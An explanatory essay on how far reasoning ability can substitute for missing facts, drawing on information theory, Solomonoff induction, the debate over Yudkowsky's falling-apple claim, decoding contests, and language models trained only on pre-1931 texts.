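# Intelligence and information: what a capable system can do without the relevant facts

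## How reasoning ability differs from the facts available

People and machines use both intelligence and information to answer questions and reach goals. Intelligence is how well a system turns the facts and goals it has into correct conclusions and effective actions. Information is whatever distinguishes the actual state of the world from the alternatives. A chess grandmaster who doesn't know which hotel room a friend is staying in cannot work it out by thinking harder, but the desk clerk can simply look it up in the register.

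The difference matters for claims about what very capable AI could do. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) calls it a fantasy to expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, to answer any question. The essay sorts hard questions by the obstacle to answering them. Some need the right idea, proof or experiment, and more intelligence helps a great deal with these. No amount of intelligence can answer others, because nobody recorded the relevant facts or every trace of them has vanished. The remaining obstacles are cost, conflicting values, and processes whose outcome nobody can learn without running them. The limits are less clear when the missing facts concern another person, as when a system has to persuade a stranger or beat an opponent it has never seen play. The system may have plenty of population knowledge, meaning facts about people or opponents in general,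 but no target-specific information, meaning facts about this particular person.

Information can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one hotel room among 256 equally likely ones takes eight bits, because halving the options eight times leaves one room. The number of bits depends on the reasoner's prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence. Learning that something with prior probability *p* has happened yields log₂(1/*p*) bits, so learning something the reasoner was already sure of yields none.

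Knowledge is harder to define. MacFarlane's *Information, Knowledge & Intelligence* describes it as a store of information that has proved useful for acting, and intelligence as the capacity to use information when something unforeseen happens. This definition of knowledge is adequate for most purposes, but it leaves open whether people know something that follows from their stored information if they have never worked it out.

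The phrase "effective actions" also needs some care, because effectiveness depends on power as well as intelligence. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, because by that standard Stalin, who had armies and a state, was the most intelligent person who ever lived. This is a good objection, and comparing systems that have the same resources as well as the same facts avoids the problem.

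### Older versions of the distinction

McCarthy and Hayes made this distinction in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), dividing intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds a solution and decides what to do.

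They illustrated the division with two imaginary programs. A "reasoning program" stores sentences in a formal language and searches for a strategy that it can prove will reach its goal. Its information is adequate if the sentences logically imply that some strategy will work, even if the program can't find it. The "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", doesn't search. A human gives it the steps of a proof, and it acts once it has verified them. In a later lecture, McCarthy left search aside and restated the epistemological half as three questions about what kinds of facts an observer can get given its opportunities to observe, how a computer's memory can represent them, and which rules allow legitimate conclusions from them.

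McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 definition requires an intelligent entity to be able to ask itself whether it can figure something out or must get information from someone or something else. Intelligence therefore includes the ability to notice that a fact is missing and get it, but not the fact itself.

*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) considers how an observer can predict what a system will do. At what Newell called the knowledge level, the observer ignores the machinery and describes only what the agent knows, wants and can do. The observer then predicts behaviour from a single law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever the observer has to attribute to the agent for these predictions to be correct. The data structures and procedures belong to the level below, the symbol level, and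 Newell summed up their role in the slogan "representation = knowledge + access". Access requires computation, which uses resources. On this view, reasoning ability is mostly the quality of a system's access to what it already has.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offers a way to measure intelligence, which neither of these accounts does. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have anticipated, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any amount of it with unlimited training data or by writing the answers into the program. A test of intelligence therefore has to control for built-in knowledge and practice.

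Chollet also puts a number on how much the practice leaves open. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, and *TrainSol* the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice. The generalization difficulty of the task is

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

where *H(Sol)* is the length of *Sol* and the numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns *TrainSol* into *Sol*. At zero, whatever worked in practice also works on the test. Near one, practice was almost no help.

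According to Chollet, assumptions close the gap when anything does. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, by which any two optimization methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can beat chance only by suiting the problems it actually meets. Humans seem to be born with such assumptions, for instance that objects persist and that agents pursue goals. This makes the line between intelligence and information blurrier than the definitions suggest. Chollet counts assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence and assumptions about what the world contains as prior knowledge that a test must control for, and he admits that the boundary between them is subjective. (His "priors" cover all built-in knowledge, a wider use of the word than the probabilities defined above.) A dialogue titled *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning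 is a sign of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion reduces to it. For separating reasoning from facts, the useful part of Chollet's account is his rule of comparing systems only after equalizing what they start with, which holds even if intelligence is more than efficient learning.

### The limit on processing

Newell remarked in passing that an agent's processing "cannot go beyond the knowledge given". Information theory has an exact version of this, the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the fact in question, *Y* the evidence about it, and *Z* whatever a reasoner computes from the evidence. If *X* influences *Z* only by way of *Y*, then

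$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The mutual information between *X* and *Y*, written *I(X;Y)*, is the average number of bits by which seeing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If *X* is a fact and *Y* is the evidence, no calculation on *Y*, however ingenious, can yield more information about *X* than *Y* already contains.

Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 10 at random and reveals only whether it is odd or even. Identifying the number takes log₂10, or about 3.32, bits of information, and the clue provides one. Without the other 2.32 bits, the best possible guesser is right one time in five, the same as a child who understands the clue.

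The inequality limits how much a reasoner can learn from the data, and most reasoners learn well below that limit. A radiologist and a layperson can look at the same X-ray, and only the radiologist sees the fracture. The image carries the same information about the bone in both cases, but intelligence and training let the radiologist extract more of it. To an observer, it can look as if the radiologist has produced information from nothing.

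Logicians who study knowledge reach a similar limit without using probabilities. In their framework, an agent's local state is everything available to it at a given moment, and the agent can tell two situations apart only if its local state differs between them. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) applies this framework to people operating machines, using the example of a car with a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver cannot tell whether the fluid is leaking but still above the critical level. If the light is unreliable, the driver cannot even tell whether there is enough fluid. Reasoning cannot settle either question, because the driver has the same information whichever answer is true.

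### Why thinking still produces new knowledge

The inequality seems to rule out learning by reasoning alone, yet mathematicians learn new things without observing anything. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a paradox. In the standard theories of information, a deterministic procedure cannot meaningfully add to the information in its input, and a proof is a deterministic consequence of its axioms. Learning a theorem that follows from the axioms should therefore yield zero bits, because the theorem was certain all along.

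Finzi and colleagues argue that the way out is to drop the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited time could try every possible seed and see that the string contains no more information than the seed did. Cryptographers believe that some generators produce strings that no observer with realistic computing time can tell from coin flips. If they are right, the same string is far less predictable to an observer with limited time than to one with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information. But if information means what distinguishes the actual world from the alternatives, the gain is better described as knowledge. A theorem holds in all the alternatives, so it doesn't distinguish between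 them, but nobody can rely on it until someone proves it.

Philosophers call knowing everything that one's beliefs imply "logical omniscience", and no real reasoner has it. Newell's theory nevertheless treats an agent that holds certain logical sentences as knowing everything that anyone could infer from them. Newell conceded that counterexamples are trivial to find, but defended the knowledge level as an approximation. It works for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house or add a column of numbers, but fails for someone who has just seen a new set of axioms. Moses and Shamo account for this limit in their model by capping the number of inferences an operator can make at one time. A driver who sees a 25 mph sign and a speedometer at 40 will conclude that a ticket may follow, but no one could follow a long enough chain of such inferences.

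Two people can have all the relevant facts and still differ greatly in how quickly they solve a problem, as an old puzzle that Newell discusses illustrates. The task is to decide whether dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard that is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares. Someone who tries out layouts will be at it for a very long time. Someone who counts colours can show in a minute that it's impossible, because opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and every domino covers one of each.

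The AI-written proofs of 2026 are the same thing on a much larger scale. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The groups that certified it stated that the code depends directly only on Mathlib, an existing library of formal mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲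 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof needed no new data, because the answer followed from premises that mathematicians already accepted, though none of them had managed to derive it in 167 years.

Claude had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, so it did not start from three axioms alone. But earlier theorems also follow from axioms, so a library of them is best thought of as saved reasoning, which a reasoner without limits could do without. How much the 2026 proofs relied on old ideas is still unclear. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things people had already toyed with, whereas the full proof seemed at first glance to have "completely different ingredients".

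Other results from the year suggest that many unsolved mathematical problems were already within reach of existing models. In August OpenAI announced that its model Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten major open problems. Two models already in public use then proved one of these results too. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi described a "mathematical proofs overhang", in which the only barrier had often been asking the right question. The announcement helped remove that barrier by showing everyone which questions were worth asking. In October OpenAI released 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems it had given a model. The average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.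 Most of the 4,000 problems were not solved, so these systems are also far from logical omniscience.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This could happen to even a very intelligent model if it lacks the relevant facts. A wedding planner needs to know which guests are vegetarian and which are no longer speaking to each other, and a model can't deduce these facts from axioms.

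### Four ways of coping with a missing fact

Even a very intelligent system can't literally make up for knowledge it lacks, because nobody can use a fact they don't have. But people say that someone "lacks" a fact in quite different situations, and in most of them the system can still do something.

- The doctor may derive the fact. The patient's file records an allergy to penicillin, and amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so amoxicillin is dangerous for this patient. The file never mentions amoxicillin, but the conclusion follows with certainty. The cost is thought.
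- The doctor may infer it from clues. The symptoms, together with which bacteria usually cause them, make one culprit likely. The cost is a chance of being wrong.
- The doctor may obtain it, by asking the patient or sending a sample to a laboratory. This takes time and money, and sometimes it tips off the other side, although bacteria don't mind.
- The doctor may choose an action that works whatever the fact is, such as an antibiotic that kills all the likely culprits. The fact stays unknown. The cost is whatever a precisely aimed treatment would have done better.

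Intelligence helps in different ways with deriving a missing fact, inferring it from clues, obtaining it, and acting without it. It can be enough by itself to derive a fact. In inference, it brings a reasoner closer to the limit set by the clues, but even Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computer program that could have produced the data, can't exceed that limit. Obtaining a fact requires access to the world as well as a good question. When the fact can't be obtained, a reasoner may still be able to invent an action that works whatever the fact is.

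How well a system can infer a missing fact depends on how that fact was produced. If a machine draws a number from 1 to 10 at random and gives no clue, every guess has a 10% chance of being right, whoever makes it. If a person picks the number, a guesser can do better by knowing that people favour 7. Suppose 25% of people pick 7 and the rest spread evenly over the other nine numbers. Always guessing 7 is then right 25% of the time. The average uncertainty falls only from 3.32 bits to 3.19, but the success rate is two and a half times as high, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how useful a fact is.

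The guesser's advantage in this game comes from knowledge about people in general, not about the particular person. Cleverness doesn't provide it. A parrot that only says "seven" would do just as well, while a genius who had never heard anything about human beings would have only a 10% chance of guessing correctly.

### What a missing fact is worth

Decision theory has a direct measure of what a fact is worth, the value of information: how much better the best informed choice does, on average, than the best uninformed one. Write *s* for the unknown fact, *a* for an action and *U(a,s)* for how well the action turns out. Then

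$$\text{value of information} = E\big[\max_a U(a,s)\big] - \max_a E\big[U(a,s)\big]$$

In the first term, the chooser learns *s* and picks the best action for it, and the formula averages over the possible values of *s*. In the second, the chooser must pick one action without knowing *s*. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when learning *s* would not improve the choice.

Suppose a speaker has two arguments. Argument A persuades 60% of people, and argument B persuades only the other 40%. A speaker who can't tell which group a listener belongs to does best by always using A, and succeeds with 60% of people. A speaker who can tell succeeds with everyone, a gain of 40 percentage points.

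If there is also an argument C that persuades 90% of listeners of every sort, the uninformed persuader can switch to it and persuade 90%. Perfect knowledge of the listener can then add at most 10 percentage points. The better general argument has removed at least three quarters of the value of knowing the listeners, even though the persuader has learned nothing new about them.

Imperfect clues do even worse. Suppose the persuader has a clue that identifies the listener's sort correctly 80% of the time. With only A and B to choose from, following the clue succeeds with 80% of people, so it is worth 20 points. Once C is available, the clue is worth nothing. When it points to A, A has about an 86% chance of working, and when it points to B, B has about a 73% chance. Both are below C's 90%, so the persuader should use C and ignore the clue. Trials that give a persuader personal data about its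 listeners in effect measure where real messages fall between these cases.

Greater intelligence can make information more valuable or less. In the earlier example, a persuader who has thought only of argument A gains nothing from knowing the listener, because it has no other argument to switch to. Thinking of B raises the value of that knowledge from 0 to 40 points, and then thinking of C lowers it to 10 or less. A cleverer persuader may therefore need facts about its listener more than a dull one does, or hardly at all, depending on which arguments there are to find.

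## The falling apple and the message from the stars

A much-disputed claim about how little data a superintelligence would need comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The changes appear synchronized only from Earth. People treat bright and dim as the two values of a bit and try to work out what the sequence means.

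The first message lasts about a month and a half and contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only a few places, and the sequence nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, so the decoders arrange it as a grid of 256 rows with 512 groups in each. The grid resembles a picture, except that neighbouring groups differ by one amount across and another amount down. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a space with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To check that a theory does more than restate the data, the decoders show students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

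A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third grid contains information about acceleration and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the decoders expect. The decoders therefore learn most of what they know from three grids and decades of thought, though their equations still don't add up to a complete physics. The story is not evidence, because Yudkowsky chose what the decoders would find.

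Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, then claims that in the real world, a superintelligence with a webcam would be directly considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The superintelligence might still favour Newton's theory at that point. Yudkowsky adds that it might guess relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. Three frames is a natural choice because two positions give a speed and a third shows whether the speed is changing. At 30 frames a second, an apple falling from rest drops about 2 centimetres between the first and third frames.

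### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can deduce, but thinks the limit is far above anything the decoders achieve. This is the limit of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s for predicting the next symbol of a sequence.

Its hypotheses are computer programs. A program is still in the running if its output begins with the data seen so far. To set the starting probabilities, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* imagines feeding a universal computer, one that can run any program, with coin flips. The flips produce any particular program of *ℓ* bits with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is then the chance that the computer prints something beginning with *x*:

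$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the computer, and the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If a 100-bit program and a 103-bit program both reproduce the data, the shorter one has eight times the weight.

After seeing *x*, the probability that the next symbol is *a* is

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

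which is the share of the surviving weight held by programs that predict *a*. When the symbol arrives, programs that predicted something else drop out, and the others keep their relative weights. The method prefers simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, but it also keeps every explanation that fits, a principle that *Algorithmic Information Theory* traces to Epicurus.

On average, one new bit can remove at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose programs with a share *q* of that probability predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0. A 1 arrives with probability *q* and removes the share 1 − *q*, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − *q* and removes *q*. The expected loss is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than one half. A surprising bit can remove much more than half, but such bits are rare.

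Counting bits makes the claim about the apple look more plausible than it is. An uncompressed frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 22 million bits, while some defenders of the claim on the internet forum LessWrong guessed that a program stating general relativity would need less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. But most pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, and a bit provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. The computational physicist titotal, who published a long reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on.

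Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because it requires summing over infinitely many programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes, however, that computable methods can get closer and closer to it. Trying every program is hopeless. Even if every atom in the observable universe tested a billion programs a second for 100 billion years, they would only get through the programs up to about 44 bytes long. A real superintelligence would need a good way to choose which programs to try.

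### Proposing a theory and confirming it

Solomonoff induction gives every program some weight before any data arrive, including programs that contain general relativity. Mathematicians also invent theories before anyone needs them, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later used. But as titotal points out, a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced anything. Yudkowsky's claim that relativity would be "under direct consideration" is interesting only if it means that relativity has enough probability to affect what the system does next.

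The version that titotal attacks is somewhat stronger than Yudkowsky's. In titotal's version, three frames of the apple would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the list of hypotheses, and one frame each of an apple and some grass would give relativity a decently high probability. Yudkowsky wrote only that a superintelligence "might guess" relativity from one frame.

Bayes' rule shows what the frames can contribute. If *D* is the data from the webcam, *E* is Einstein's theory and *N* is Newton's, then

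$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid N)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(N)}$$

The last fraction is the odds between the theories before we see the data. The preceding fraction compares how well the theories predict the data, and it differs from 1 only if they predict noticeably different frames.

At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about

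$$\frac{GM}{rc^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Seven parts in 10 billion of a one-metre fall is 0.7 nanometres. If the webcam's picture is 1,080 pixels high and covers that metre, a pixel corresponds to about 0.9 millimetres, more than a million times as much. Even a perfect camera might not help, because the superintelligence doesn't know the Earth's mass. It has to estimate the strength of gravity from the fall itself, and a slightly different estimate would absorb the discrepancy.

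The apple's motion therefore does not change the odds between Einstein's theory and Newton's, and only the prior could favour Einstein's. Astronomers had much better evidence. Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers confirmed with special equipment during an eclipse.

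### What the webcam misses

Even titotal thinks some of the early steps look feasible. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple could reveal that it's a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third could suggest acceleration. After that, additional frames quickly become less useful, because frame 21 of a steady fall adds almost no information to the first 20.

Even Newton's theory is hard to reach from there. It implies that any two apples attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than 3 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds that would move each of them about a nanometre. (The figure in titotal's post is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times as hard. On a webcam, two apples falling side by side show no sign of attraction, which looks like evidence against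 Newton. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

The fall has simpler explanations than attraction between masses. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the superintelligence has to suppose that an unseen body, about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in view, lies below the picture. Several commenters thought this less outlandish than it sounds, since anyone who considers attraction between masses will soon consider planets. They also pointed out that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, where a force that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of the distance. These are fair reasons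 to propose the law, and titotal accepted that it would be worth considering. But the frames can't confirm it, because Newtonian gravity strengthens by only about 3 parts in 10 million over a one-metre fall.

The spaceship is an awkward example for the sceptics because Einstein's route to general relativity began with the observation that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small enough region. A superintelligence that noticed this ambiguity might well start thinking about relativity, though it would still have no evidence for it.

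### Could relativity win on simplicity?

If only the prior can favour Einstein, much depends on which theory has the shorter program. Newton's looks simpler to most people. One commenter suspected that this is because people are so used to flat space that they don't count it as part of the theory's complexity. A superintelligence that knew the mathematics of curved space equally well, the commenter argued, could write Einstein's equations in a few symbols. The commenter added that Newton's theory is easier to simulate, but that this doesn't matter because the prior penalizes long programs, not slow ones. This is only partly right, since a program in Solomonoff induction has to print the actual pixels, and the instructions for solving the equations therefore also count towards its length.

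For a falling apple in a room, titotal would leave out both theories and write a shorter program that applies a constant downward acceleration. General relativity would be preferable to that rule only if it explained something else in the data. Both sides of the exchange agreed that general relativity becomes much more natural to someone who already has evidence for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. Einstein had that evidence from Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and experiments on the speed of light. The commenter who defended relativity's simplicity declined to defend the claim about three frames.

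Other defenders looked for the missing evidence in the rest of the picture. A real photograph of an apple contains shadows, coloured fringes from the lens and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. A superintelligence might use these to work out how light behaves, then infer electromagnetism, and from there reach relativity. This seems the most promising route because it doesn't depend on measuring gravity. But a webcam records only three broad colour channels, and the superintelligence doesn't know which wavelengths they cover, or even that light has wavelengths. Nobody has shown that an ordinary webcam picture contains enough detail for the later steps.

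The pictures in titotal's post were computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so readers who tried to deduce relativity from them could not have succeeded. This shows that a picture of an apple doesn't guarantee any particular physics, but a rendered apple also lacks the incidental optical detail that defenders were relying on.

A further problem is the number of bits needed to describe the camera and the scene. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the universe can predict what an observer sees only if it includes the observer's location. By the same reasoning, a program that predicts webcam frames from the laws of physics must also specify a planet, an apple, a camera and the camera's direction. One commenter expected this to take far more bits than the laws themselves, so that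 Solomonoff induction would favour odder laws with a simpler link to the pixels. Another guessed that a megabyte would be enough, which the bits saved by predicting a few frames could offset.

Einstein's and Newton's theories need much the same description of the camera and scene, so the length of that description hardly affects the comparison between them. It matters when either theory is compared with a program that just draws a red disc moving down a green background. Nobody has calculated the lengths of these programs, so Yudkowsky's claim remains possible. But if relativity ranks high after three frames, it will be because of its simplicity or the behaviour of light, not because of how the apple fell.

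### The dispute over "magic"

In June 2022 a LessWrong contributor wrote that they no longer believed intelligence was "magical", and gave the apple as an example. They remembered Yudkowsky as claiming that the laws of physics could be inferred from a single frame, which is stronger than what he wrote.

They also argued that better prediction brings sharply diminishing returns. An insurer that charges $100,000 for a policy that pays out $1 million breaks even on average if it can pick customers who have a 90% chance of not claiming. Raising that chance to 99% earns it an average of $90,000 per customer, raising it to 99.9% adds $9,000, and raising it to 99.99% adds $900. The arithmetic is correct, but the returns diminish because the payout is fixed, so there is less to gain as errors become rarer. They would not diminish this way in a contest where a slight edge decides who takes everything.

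*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a post from 2025, offers human feats as evidence for the other side. Trevor Rainbolt, who identifies places from photographs, recognized Indonesia from a picture of only blue sky and Jordan from its pavement. Commenters objected that the video of these guesses was a selection of Rainbolt's best and that Rainbolt credits the skill largely to deliberate practice. A practised player has learned from a huge number of labelled photographs which skies and pavements go with which countries. This is an impressive use of population knowledge, but the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's example has seen only three frames.

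### Decoding contests

The 2022 dispute led to an experiment called the Alien Message contest. The organiser posted a binary file on LessWrong, with a cover story about a friend at NASA, and gave readers two weeks to work out together how the file had been made. Ideally, they would write a short program that generated it.

The file contained 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. A simple rule produced the rest. The generating program reads the next two numbers in the list, *x* and *y*. If both lie between −2 and 2, it adds three numbers to the end of the list,

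$$xy+1,\qquad x-y,\qquad y-x$$

and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds *x*/2 and moves on one place.

Readers solved it in two days. Several noticed that the file repeated in blocks of eight bytes. One tried reading each block as a double-precision floating-point number, the standard way for computers to store decimals, and got values between about −4 and 4.2. Many of the early ones were tidy decimals, and some came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. Another reader saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones, found the remaining formulas by experiment, and wrote a short program whose output matched the file exactly.

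Some participants complained that the encoding was too familiar for an alien message. Recognizing it took knowledge of human computers, and the decoders in Yudkowsky's story could not have had similar knowledge of the aliens' computers. The organiser regretted the choice and judged the puzzle a little too easy, partly because the file recorded every number the system had produced, while a real observer would have only some measurements from a much larger system. The organiser still counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence. That seems right, because people did recover an exact rule from data that nobody had explained to them. However, the file contained every number they needed, whereas a webcam doesn't record the mass of the Earth.

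The organiser then posted a sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. The script that generated the new file was about as short as the first solution and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. The organiser wrote that they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one" and was soon discussing an easier replacement. By May 2024 nobody had posted a solution in the discussion below it. This is weak evidence of how hard the puzzle was, since one reader thought that many people had used up their effort and interest on the first contest. If it was as hard as the organiser thought, the obstacle was finding the program, not a lack of data.

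Another challenge from the same debate more closely resembled the falling-apple example. A sceptic disguised a photograph as the output of an alien sensor by using an unfamiliar layout and adding noise. A participant worked out that the bits came in groups of seven, that the last bit in each group was an error check, and that four groups made up a pixel. This was enough to recover a recognizable picture, which a reverse image search identified as a stock photo of bismuth.

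The participant's shortest description of the file took about 712,000 bytes, of which the random noise accounted for about 465,000. It contained no three-dimensional model of the crystal and no account of how light reflects from it. The participant thought that such a model might save more bytes than it took up with dozens of photographs from different angles, but not with one. The participant was not a superintelligence, so a shorter description may exist. But the result suggests that a single image can be too little data for an explanation in terms of objects and light to shorten the description.

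In a larger trial in May 2023, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars sent a simulated alien message to Earth for an art project. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), three observatories received the signal, and a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw data in ten days. A father and daughter took about a year to understand it. The message was an image of five clusters of dots, which they could recognize as amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, because chemists had already described these molecules. The artist who led the project, Daniela de Paulis, did not say what the amino acids were supposed to mean, and ESA's *to mars and back* describes the interpretation as still open.

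## Models trained on old texts and tests in invented worlds

The science of 1911 probably contained enough information to reach general relativity, because Albert Einstein completed the theory in 1915 without any decisive new measurement. Nobody has shown that three webcam frames of a falling apple contain enough. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a test in which developers would train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity by itself. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), Hassabis expects an AI system to pass within the next decade.

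*Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that passing the test would take superintelligence, since Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. The objection is fair if the test is used to recognize human-level AI, but a very hard test is useful for finding out how far reasoning can go with a fixed set of facts.

Five academics published a stricter version in May 2026. An expert committee chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen and assembles a dataset of what people knew before it. Examiners check that the system had no other source of knowledge during training. They then present the open problems of the time without stressing the clues that turned out to matter. The system passes if it produces a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. The attempt ends when the system declares that it has succeeded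 or that it cannot.

In this version the system may also ask for experiments, which Hassabis's proposal doesn't mention. Human assistants supply a result if scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. If the period's equipment wasn't good enough, the system can suggest another approach, and the assistants carry it out. The system therefore has to notice which facts it is missing as well as reason from the ones it has. The proposal doesn't specify how much time the system gets or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

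### Talkie and its modern twin

Several groups have started building models trained only on old texts, often called "vintage" models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training data was 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. General relativity was famous by 1930, so researchers can't use talkie for Hassabis's test, but they could ask it for later ideas, such as the computing machine that Alan Turing described in 1936.

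Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of talkie, which has the same design and used the same amount of computing but learned from web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. The gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that were anachronistic for 1930, which talkie's texts could not have covered. The two models performed about equally well on language understanding and numeracy.

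The other half may not reflect weak reasoning either. Talkie learned from scans that optical character recognition (OCR) software had turned into text. This software makes many errors on old pages, so many of the facts in the books never reached the model intact. In a passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4". In controlled trials, models trained on raw OCR text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

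The researchers then tested whether models trained without any text about digital computers could learn to program. They showed the models a few functions in the programming language Python, asked for a new one, and allowed 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best-known case, the researchers gave talkie a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

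Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts a model that makes small changes to its examples will sometimes get one right by luck. The test is still a good one because the examples in the prompt provide the missing facts about Python, so the result depends mostly on how well the model can use them.

### Facts that leak in

A vintage model is only useful for testing discovery if it lacks the later facts. Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. It also gave some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old books often carry modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents have the wrong date in their records. Levine and colleagues' filter did not catch all of this later text.

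Later knowledge can also enter a model after its main training. The developers of talkie used Claude, a modern model, to grade its answers when training it for conversation, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep later knowledge out of their own model, TypewriterLM. When they taught it to follow instructions, they allowed only answers whose words, apart from a short list of function words, appeared in a source text from before 1914.

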